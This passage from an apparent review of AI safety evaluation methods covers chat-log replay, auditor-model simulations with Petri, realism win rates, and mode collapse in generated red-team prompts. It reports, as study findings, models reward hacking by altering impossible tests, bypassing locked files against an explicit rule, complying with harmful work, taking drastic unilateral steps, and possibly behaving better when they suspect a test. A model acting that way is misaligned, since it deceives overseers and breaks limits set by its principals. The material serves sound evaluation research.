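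WildChat's users are also unusual. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected the chats by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site used mainly by AI developers, and warn that people in IT are probably over-represented and that anonymity may have attracted users with more offensive requests. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later edition with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat does not represent typical use. By the end of the period they studied, simple factual queries made up 49 per cent of tasks in Copilot but 17 per cent in WildChat, where 55 per cent of tasks were requests to generate text.

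Datasets of real conversations also contain repeats. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed near-copies from 478,498 English WildChat conversations, leaving 384,336, about a fifth fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent the same jailbreak, a ready-made text for getting round a model's rules, a total of 3,903 times. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 2 per cent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction's share of the sample from 34 to 7.1 per cent.

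Repetition in a log reflects how people use the product, whereas repetition in a generated set, such as the same approaching deadline in hundreds of scenarios, reflects the generator. If 211 people paste in the same text, a forecast of the failure rate should include it as often as it occurs. Removing the copies would make the forecast worse, even though the set would be more varied. A few very active users are a harder case, because the bank has to decide whether it wants the failure rate per conversation or the rate a typical customer would experience.

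### What the logs leave out

Replaying past chats cannot test requests that users have not yet made. If the bank's next assistant can make transfers for the first time, no past chat will contain a customer trying to trick it into making one. A bank launching its first assistant has no chats to replay. Williams and colleagues caution that their results within the GPT-5 series do not show that the method would still work after a large jump in model capabilities.

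Replaying conversations can miss rare failures even when there are plenty of logs. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a million replays. Missing it matters most when the failure is severe, such as a leak of every customer's records.

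The study's sample also left out much of ChatGPT's traffic: temporary chats, business accounts, use through other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. These exclusions, made for privacy or technical reasons, remove particular scenarios. The sample would never include a customer who uploads a letter with hidden instructions, for example. Someone planning a fraud also has good reason to choose a temporary chat, although the study did not measure whether such people do.

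Attackers in the logs were responding to the old model. If it gave an attacker the answer at once, the log contains only the first attempt. The new model might refuse that attempt but comply with a second, which the attacker never had to make. The replay would record only the refusal, so the new model would look safer than the old one.

The forecast and the outcome can agree and both be wrong, because the same judge produces both. A judge that misses one-word leaks will miss them before and after the launch, so the bank's forecast would look accurate even though both rates were too low. For several kinds of dishonesty, the judge also relies on a chain of thought that accurately shows what the model is doing, which future models may not provide.

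Williams and colleagues argue for keeping stress tests, and OpenAI calls replay a complement to red teaming rather than a replacement. Williams and colleagues reason that developers need to know about severe failures even when these are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, and that only a test that deliberately creates the dangerous situation can be expected to find them. They suggest that future versions of replay could include a larger share of risky conversations and then correct the failure rates for the skewed sample. This would help find rare failures if the logs contain conversations that could lead to them, but somebody would still have to write scenarios for dangers that come from abilities the old model lacked.

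## Simulating a deployment with an auditor model

A tester can use a simulation to check for a danger that the bank's chat logs don't contain, such as a customer tricking the next assistant into making a transfer. The tester describes the situation in a few sentences, and a language model called the auditor acts it out. The auditor plays both the customer and the bank's computer systems, choosing each step based on what the assistant has just done. Much of the research on such simulations uses Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025.

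### From a seed instruction to a transcript

An audit starts from a seed instruction, the tester's short brief to the auditor. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) recommends writing it like a brief to a human colleague, with the scenario, the tools and the strategy but not every technical detail. The bank's tester might ask the auditor to find out whether the assistant will move money for someone who is not the account holder. The tester would tell the auditor to play the holder's nephew, who helps her with her bills, and to give the assistant one tool for looking up accounts and another for making transfers.

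The auditor then writes the assistant's system prompt, defines the two tools and sends the nephew's opening message. The look-up tool has no database behind it, so when the target calls it, the auditor makes up a record for the aunt and sends it back as the tool's result. If the target refuses the transfer, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, so one audit may contain several branches. At the end, a judge model reads the transcript, picks out passages as evidence and scores the target. By default, it uses 36 scales, including deceiving the user and self-preservation.

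To try another scenario, the tester only has to write another brief. For its first published results, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions with five auditors on each of 14 models. It warns that a model's average score on a given scale means little in absolute terms, because many of the seeds aren't designed to elicit the behaviour that scale measures. It considers comparisons between models more informative.

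Auditor models given vague instructions fill the gaps badly. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or badgered the target until it gave in. They also invented tools with vague names such as "process_financial_data". In tests of whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so a target that then named one was only responding to a hint. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions several times, which reduced these faults but did not remove them.

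### How the target can tell

The target may notice that the nephew isn't real. If it then behaves better than it would with a customer, the audit makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 60 of every 100 audits as tests, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the rest. The tester records a failure rate of 4.6 per cent, but the rate with customers is 10 per cent if the model never takes them for testers. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) point out in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that, in the worst case, a scheming model could behave well whenever it suspects a test, and audits would consistently underestimate the danger.

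In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) cite work in which some models said in 17 to 21 per cent of audits that they suspected a test.

Some signs of a test come from a poor simulation. The look-up tool might show a balance of £4,000 and, two messages later, £400, or the nephew might write flawless paragraphs while supposedly standing at a shop till. A better auditor would avoid these mistakes. Other signs come from the task. If a relative wants money from an old woman's account and the assistant has the power to send it, the scenario looks like a test however well the auditor writes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which takes this distinction from earlier work by Souly and colleagues, gives unusual authority, sensitive information and contradictory goals as examples of signs that come from the task. A tester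 cannot simply remove them, because they often trigger the behaviour that the seed is meant to measure.

### Realism win rate

The easiest way to detect suspicion is to search the target's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses any suspicion the target doesn't write down. Another way is to show a model the finished transcript and ask it to rate the transcript's realism from 0 to 10. When Kissane and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratings clustered around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

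They preferred the realism win rate, which Williams and colleagues applied to their Codex simulation. The tester pairs each audit with real transcripts and counts how often the judge finds the audit more realistic. If there are 25 real transcripts and the judge picks the audit over five of them, the audit has a win rate of 20 per cent. The tester then averages the win rates of all the audits.

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the two kinds of measure as rough bounds on how much a model suspects it is being tested. Its unprompted remarks give a lower bound, and its ability to pick out the test when asked is probably closer to an upper bound.

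The win rate depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. Kissane and colleagues used two sets. The first had 25 sessions from Kissane's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second had ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations that involved misuse or harmful requests, and ten with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Ordinary coding sessions contain little drama, so a judge can do well on the first set by always picking the more dramatic transcript as the test.

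Kissane and colleagues confirmed this bias by pairing real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful WildChat conversations as tests, although every transcript was real. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did this less often. A low win rate can therefore mean that the simulation is poor or just that the situation is unusual. If the bank compares the nephew's audit with 25 chats about lost cards, the result will partly measure how rare requests like his are. Real chats where someone asks about another person's account would make a fairer comparison.

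A tester can also correct for the bias by measuring the win rate of real transcripts in the same way. Lim and Neo (2026) did this for ten real coding sessions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* and got 43 per cent. An audit in their study therefore had to reach about that rate, rather than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, to pass for a real session.

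Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target itself as the judge, which is reasonable because the simulation has to look real to the target. But this makes win rates for different targets hard to compare. In one of their experiments, standard Petri audits had a win rate of 66 per cent with Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and 3 per cent with the much stronger Opus 4.7. The auditor and the seeds were the same, so most of the gap probably reflects how good each model is at spotting a test.

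### Better briefs and real materials

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, included two changes meant to make the auditor's work more believable. A separate model, the realism classifier, checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand. They added names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, cut language implying that nobody was watching, and made the opportunity to misbehave come later in the conversation and stand out less.

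Anthropic tested the changes on ten target models with two auditors. On its own Claude models, the median relative fall in evaluation awareness was 21.7 per cent with the new seeds, 37.2 per cent with the classifier and 47.3 per cent with both. With both changes, a model that had voiced suspicion in 20 per cent of audits would still do so in about 10.5 per cent. The figures cover only suspicion that the models wrote down, the measure Anthropic had used to guide its revisions. Anthropic expects that unspoken suspicion fell too but has no firm evidence of how much.

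The auditor in Petri 2.0 still has to make up the whole deployment. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to search and copy or adapt. In their main experiment, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug without changing the program's tests, one of which was impossible to pass. A target that changed that test anyway was reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success instead of doing the work. Across five seeds of this kind, with ten audits each, the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

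Some codebases closely matched the seeds. For example, the library held a real bug from a plotting program, and one seed was about plotting. Codebases that matched less closely did only slightly worse. When the auditor had the library, the judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often, but it flagged contradictions between tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the richer environments.

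In a more dramatic scenario, the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can block its own shutdown. Even with the library's real materials, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed with more detail, including a demanding research project for the target to work on, raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library to the new seed raised it to 19.3. These audits were compared with the mixed set of real transcripts, while the bug-fixing audits were compared with coding sessions, so the sizes of the gains in the two scenarios are not comparable. Still, this audit seems to have been recognizable more because of its story than because of its surroundings.

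When the target is a bank's chatbot, much of what it sees is written by the customer. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real user messages for inspiration, but this brought no substantial benefit. A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, describes a more ambitious attempt. The researchers took opening messages from WildChat and had a language model write a short description of each. They then showed many pairs of descriptions and messages to a version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training. Given a new description, the model could write a message in the style of a real user.

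The auditor used this generator in audits for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The win rate rose from 23 to 47 per cent for the opening message alone, but did not improve for whole audits.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 per cent of transcripts, down from 21 per cent. But it still cited harmful subject matter and stories that unfolded too neatly. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful subject matter but rarely a neat story. The objection to harmful subject matter therefore looks largely like a bias of the judge, while neat stories seem to be a real difference between audits and real conversations. If the nephew in the bank example asks a harmless question, brings up his aunt in his third message and asks for the transfer by his sixth, the conversation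 will still look planned, even with hurried spelling.

### Refining every step

*Improving audit realism with inference-time compute* points out that methods like these give a single improvement and require fresh materials for each kind of task. Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted a method that would keep improving an audit as testers spent more computing power on it. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the target model explains what would make the draft look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one. In the version they tested most widely, the auditor writes four drafts at every step and takes each through two rounds of criticism. The four results then compete in a knockout.

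They also built DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, where SWE stands for software engineering). A harness is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. DISH runs the target inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or its OpenAI and Google counterparts, so the target gets the same system prompt and tool definitions as in deployment. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the software's documentation, the auditor still makes up the results of most tool calls. The auditor also rewrites details that the harness adds to the conversation, such as the name of the working folder, to fit the scenario.

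The win rates below are percentages. Those for critique refinement come from 149 seeds of many kinds, and those for DISH come from 12 coding seeds, each in two wordings.

| Target model | Standard audit, 149 seeds | With critique refinement | Standard audit, coding seeds | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 1 | 2 |
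| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Every rate rose, but for DISH only the gains on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. On the coding seeds, combining DISH with critique refinement did better than either alone for every target, reaching 9 per cent on GPT-5.5. The strongest models still pick out the test more than 90 per cent of the time.

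Critique refinement has an advantage on this measure because the same model chooses between drafts and later compares the whole transcript with real ones. The gain is more credible because two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested and found fewer after refinement, although GPT-5.5 had made very few to begin with.

The refinement also pulls audits away from their seeds. For example, a critic might flag a nephew's request to move his aunt's money as unrealistic because people seldom ask a bank's chatbot to do that. The auditor might then replace it with a question about opening hours, which would be realistic but would test nothing. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how well each audit kept to the purpose of its seed, from 0 to 1. The score fell for all four targets, with the largest drop for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73.

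In a small trial, Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 had taken the seed's goal into account in about 9 per cent of its critiques, compared with 49 per cent for Opus. The gain in realism remained when the researchers looked only at audits that had stayed about as close to their seeds as before, so the drift does not explain it away.

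They also compared refinement with longer audits that used a similar amount of compute, in which the auditor had 235 turns instead of 30 and could try several branches. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch reached a win rate of 18 per cent, against 28 per cent for refinement on the same seeds. But the worst branch contained more serious misbehaviour than the refined audit. A bank that only wants to know whether its assistant can be persuaded to make a transfer should therefore use its compute for more attempts. Refinement is the better choice for a tester who suspects that the target behaves well only when it recognises a test.

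Dramatic seeds explain only part of the remaining gap, because something in the simulation itself still makes it recognisable. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Although these tasks were genuine, neither DISH nor critique refinement alone brought the win rate up to 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

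Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions short and had the auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges, playing both the user and the tools. Unlike a replay of user logs, this lets the tester steer the conversation towards a chosen danger. These audits had a win rate of 42 per cent, almost the same as the 43 per cent for the original sessions, while audits built from scratch on the same seeds had a win rate of 29 per cent.

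This is the closest match in any of these studies, but part of it comes from the method, because the judge reads the whole transcript, including the genuine beginning. The 90 audits came from only ten source sessions, and differences between those sessions accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in win rates. The judge was also the same model as the auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the stronger models in the table might have noticed more.

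### Whether realism changes the behaviour

Kissane and colleagues also counted how often Sonnet 4.5 reward hacked by altering the impossible test. The real materials had raised the win rate sevenfold, but they did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, did it slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the estimates were very uncertain.

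The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. First, the judge still identified the audit in about two out of three pairs when the library was used, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are being tested. Second, the auditor's seed instructions were to try new phrasings if the target behaved well and to stop once the target cheated. With repeated attempts, the auditor can get the same final result even if the target has become less likely to cheat on each one.

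In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues found a large effect with other models. They gave Petri's auditor the codebase of an open-source tool that checks database scripts for security faults. They paired two auditors with two targets and ran 20 audits for each pair and condition. Three judge models scored reward hacking and realism from 1 to 10.

| Auditor and target | Reward hacking, no codebase | With codebase | Realism, no codebase | With codebase |
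|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, the scores were already near the bottom of the scale and had almost no room to fall, so those pairs cannot show whether a codebase matters. The effect also did not clearly extend to other behaviour. In sycophancy audits with GPT-5.6 Sol, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0.

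Slater and colleagues then ran the original five seeds from Kissane's study with its library of materials. Reward hacking fell clearly in three of the four pairs when their judges scored it, but the fall was no longer significant when the same judges answered the yes-or-no question that Kissane and colleagues had used. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different models and a yes-or-no question misses cases where a target still cheats, but less badly.

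The fall in reward hacking might mean that realism makes targets more honest. Slater and colleagues suggest that a model may treat shortcuts as acceptable in a toy exercise but take more care in what looks like a working project. If so, unrealistic audits would make a model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. The realism scores fit this idea, since they rose in the two pairs where reward hacking fell. But both pairs had the same auditor, and they were the only pairs in which either score had much room to change.

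The codebase may instead have made the auditor worse at tempting the target. An auditor that invents a project can design it around a trap, but one that starts from an existing database tool has to fit the trap into that code. There is some evidence that the auditor's skill can change the scores without changing realism. In another condition, Slater and colleagues let the auditors read the abstract of a published benchmark for reward hacking and records of the target's behaviour on it. When Grok audited itself, its score rose from 4.8 to 9.1, while its realism score stayed at about 6.3. Most of this rise came from the abstract alone, which explains how to build impossible tasks.

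The extra information gave no such boost with Kissane's seeds, perhaps because they already describe the impossible test. The real materials still lowered most of the scores for these seeds, even though the auditors had been told which trap to set, and this complicates the explanation. The trap may have been harder to hide in real code, but Slater and colleagues did not test this.

The target may also never have encountered the opportunity to misbehave. Suppose that in 20 audits the target encounters an opportunity ten times and takes it four times, so it fails in 20 per cent of audits. The tester then makes the simulation more realistic and hides the opportunity among everyday details, so the target encounters it five times and takes it twice. The failure rate halves to 10 per cent, but the target still takes 40 per cent of the opportunities it encounters.

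Something like this happened with Petri 2.0. Most kinds of misbehaviour stayed about as common as before, but several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. Lim and Neo had the same difficulty with a seed in which a coding agent could use a colleague's login details without permission. The three models they tested did so in 1% to 6% of audits, but in some of the other audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the details.

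Testers can deal with this by recording which audits gave the target an opportunity to fail and reporting a second failure rate for those audits alone, much as the Singapore and Korea institutes did in their data-leak tests. Slater and colleagues average over all 20 audits in each group, so their scores do not show how many targets faced an impossible check.

More realistic audits can also bring out different misbehaviour, which an average score doesn't show. After critique refinement, the overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's score in standard audits had come from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when the auditor created a scenario with written proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody else to turn to. The refined audits never combined all three,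 and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead.

Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. It refused in standard audits, where the harmful purpose was obvious, but complied in the refined ones, often after noting the problem in its own reasoning. In those audits, the harm was a small part of routine work for a believable employer. This is probably the more useful finding for a bank, because a nephew who wants to take money is unlikely to say so and may well ask the assistant to sort out the month's bills, one of which is his.

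A realistic audit can still leave it unclear whether the target did anything wrong. In another of Lim and Neo's seeds, a coding agent had to change a file but found it locked. The three models bypassed the lock, or tried to, in 87 to 94 per cent of audits, but they may have thought it was a fault rather than a prohibition. When Lim and Neo added a rule to the project's instructions that agents must not edit locked files, two of the models stopped doing this entirely, while the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13 per cent of audits. Those cases are much better evidence of misconduct than the earlier ones because the model was breaking an explicit rule.

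### Holding the scenario still

To find out whether realism itself changes behaviour, a tester would have to keep the temptation the same and vary only the surroundings. Petri makes this difficult. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports that the auditor makes up new data, user replies and software around the target in every run, which makes repeats of one scenario hard to compare. If the nephew's aunt has £4,000 in one run and a frozen account in the next, the two runs test different things.

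According to Anthropic's announcement, Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so testers can change one without changing the other, and offers DISH as an add-on. It also works with Bloom, a companion tool for studying one behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends the Bloom version to researchers who want to measure a single behaviour reproducibly rather than explore many. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that Petri's results do not depend on a company whose models it tests.

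DISH keeps the system prompt and tools the same from run to run, but it supports only coding agents, so a bank would have to connect its own assistant. The auditor can still return a different result each time for the same tool call. To reduce this variation, the bank could write the aunt's record once and tell the auditor to use it in every run.

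## Why generated prompts repeat the same scenario

A simulated deployment starts from a brief, and a tester who needs hundreds of briefs or prompts usually has a language model write them. Language models tend to repeat the same few situations. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times for a short story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three stories printed in their paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is trying to make sense of it. Only the mugs, books and notes around the house differ. The bank's prompts about Daniel Marsh, Aisha Rahman and Tom Kowalski have the same fault.

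The likely causes lie partly in how developers train the generator and partly in how the tester uses it. Some causes have much better evidence than others.

### Raters who prefer typical text

A chat model starts as a base model, which learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. It then learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, people rate or compare answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias and show mathematically how it would narrow the range of a model's output.

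Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and r(y) the score that raters would give it. Preference training looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average score without moving too far from p:

maximise (average of r(y) under q) − β × KL(q‖p)

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the penalty for moving. Apart from a constant, this expression equals −β times the divergence between q and a distribution proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is

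q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Now suppose that the score is the answer's true usefulness u(y) plus a bonus for typicality, α × log p(y). The bonus turns into an extra power of p(y), which gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Their probabilities are then proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters have any bias towards typical text.

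Suppose the bank's tester asks for a prompt about disclosing customer data, and five scenarios would work equally well. When α is twice β, γ = 3, and the scenarios' shares change as follows.

| Scenario | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative in a family emergency | 40% | 75% |
| Supposed colleague at the bank | 25% | 18% |
| Former joint account holder | 15% | 4% |
| Debt collector | 12% | 2% |
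| Uploaded letter with hidden instructions | 8% | 1% |

The family emergency was five times as common as the letter and is now 125 times as common, because the ratio is cubed too. A set of 100 prompts would almost certainly include the letter with the original shares, but more than half of such sets would omit it with the new ones.

The example is simplified, because the formula applies to whole texts and a scenario's share is the sum over all the ways of writing it. If the relatives' messages come in thousands of different, individually rare wordings and the debt collector's in a few stock phrases, sharpening could make the collector more common. The formula therefore predicts that stock texts will be repeated, but that stock scenarios will be repeated only to the extent that they come with stock wording.

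To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, each pair answering the same question and rated equally correct. Raters still tended to score the answer with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each plus or minus 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable, so part of α may reflect real quality. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They support a positive α but do not show that γ is anywhere near 3.

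### A remedy that tests the explanation

If this explanation is right, generated prompts should vary more when the most typical answer to the request is itself varied. The most typical answer to "write a test prompt" is one stock prompt, but for "write five test prompts and give the probability of each" it should be a spread of prompts, roughly like the spread the base model learned. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of request Verbalized Sampling. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the probabilities it gave were close to how often each state appears in a public collection of training text. Direct requests repeatedly produced states such as California and Texas.

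The Verbalized Sampling paper also reports results for Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The task was to continue poems, and diversity was scored from 0 to 100. The base model scored 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30 throughout.

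Preference training halved the diversity of the direct answers, as the theory predicts. But about 70 per cent of the total loss, 24.6 points out of 34.6, happened before preference training, when the model had learned only from example answers. A bias in people's preferences between answers can't explain that part. Zhang and colleagues accept that supervised fine-tuning also narrows output. In places they describe typicality bias as aggravating other causes, which fits their figures better than their claim that it plays a central role. Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and dataset.

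The remedy's success is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because asking for probabilities may not be what makes it work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for a complete list, using simple questions that have many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the right answers when it only listed them and 87.2 per cent when it also gave probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4 and 93.8 per cent respectively. If a plain list does about as well, the gain may come mostly from having the earlier answers in view while writing the next one, which would help regardless of what caused the collapse.

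A base model may not be a better generator of red-teaming prompts than a chat model. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write programs for 108 open-ended tasks and stories for 100 writing prompts, and counted variety only among good outputs. A program had to run without errors, and two programs counted as different only if they produced different results. By this measure, preference-trained models were more diverse than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

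This is consistent with the sharpening argument. Preference-trained models produced less variety among the programs that ran, but so many more of their programs ran that the total variety was greater. In the bank's case, out of 100 prompts from each model, a base model might produce 20 usable ones covering 12 scenarios, while a chat model might produce 95 covering 15, a larger but much more repetitive set. Preference training is a well-supported cause of repetition, but avoiding it would not necessarily give the tester more scenarios.

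### Calls that start from scratch

Pipelines often send a generator the same instruction thousands of times. Each call starts without the results of the earlier ones, so the model has no information about which scenarios it has already written, even if 300 of them are family emergencies.

This follows from how such a pipeline works, so no experiment is needed to establish it. How much it matters depends on how uneven the generator's shares are. If the five bank scenarios were equally likely, 20 separate calls would produce an average of 4.9 of them. The average would be 4.7 with the base model's shares in the table and only 3 with the sharpened shares. The imbalance comes from the generator, and making separate calls doesn't correct it. A single call that asks for five different situations could in principle produce all five.

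Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of texts from both kinds of request on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per call | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, where the improvement came from asking for probabilities. A test scenario seems closer to a story than to a joke, so a plain list may not help the bank's tester much. The story ratings are also evidence that requesting probabilities is useful, although the ratings come from only ten topics.

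Lists also have a practical limit. Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls when a model has to write too many items at once, so for a set of 1,000 mathematics questions they asked for five at a time. That takes 200 calls, and the model writes each list without the others in its context. A generator could therefore write five different bank scenarios in one list and repeat the same five in every other list.

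The largest study of repetition across separate calls is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended WildChat requests, and their main results cover 25 models. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity within one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole study scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so some of the gap arises because answers to the same request share a subject. The researchers offer the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a fair baseline. Fifty people's answers to the same request would be a better baseline.

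Changing the sampling settings helps only a little. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power above 1, which has the same form as lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. A tester might therefore try to undo the sharpening by raising the temperature. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2, twice their usual setting, with a sampling rule (min-p) that blocks the least likely words to keep the text coherent. This produced fewer near-identical answers, but 61 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. One reason may be that temperature acts on one word at a time, so it can change the hospital or the relative's name without making the model more likely to start a different story.

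Rewording the request does not reliably help either. Jiang and colleagues found identical phrases in the answers to different paraphrases of one request.

### Whether a second generator helps

A tester who combines the output of several developers' models may still get repeated scenarios, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues also compared answers from different models, and the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba's Qwen series gave the same sentence word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, shared several phrases in their descriptions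 of a phone case.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers from all 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own style and ideas, they would tend to come from a single model.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining models may not bring real diversity, and they don't identify the cause. The models may have learned from the same data or from one another's output, but the developers don't publish enough detail to tell. Typicality bias could also contribute, since raters with similar tastes would push models trained on similar text towards the same answers.

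The bank therefore has reason to check a second generator before relying on it. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on short creative requests and never on test scenarios with a product, a rule and a set of records. The tester could count how many of 50 prompts from the second model describe a situation missing from the first model's set. If only two or three do, the second model is mainly adding new names to the same situations.

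### Examples and seed prompts

When the bank's tester asked for more prompts like Daniel Marsh's, the request itself probably caused much of the repetition. An example shows the generator the intended length, tone and format, but this one also contains a relative, a hospital and a reason to hurry, and nothing in it indicates which features the tester wants to keep. This effect, in which the first case narrows the later ones, is called anchoring.

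Rewriting an existing prompt also tends to repeat its scenario. Replacing Daniel with a former joint holder means changing the motive and the account record too, and a mistake in either could make the request legitimate, as in the first draft about Colin Tranter. When a generator has to vary a prompt but keep its harmful aim, changing the wording is the easiest way to follow the instruction. Surface changes of this kind produced more than half of the prompts in the set that Deniz and colleagues built.

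No experiment in these studies isolates anchoring, so this explanation is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026). For each harmful goal, the NVIDIA researchers had a large language model write up to 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request. They combined one example and one disguise into a brief for a smaller model, which wrote the attack. The attacks tended to reuse both.

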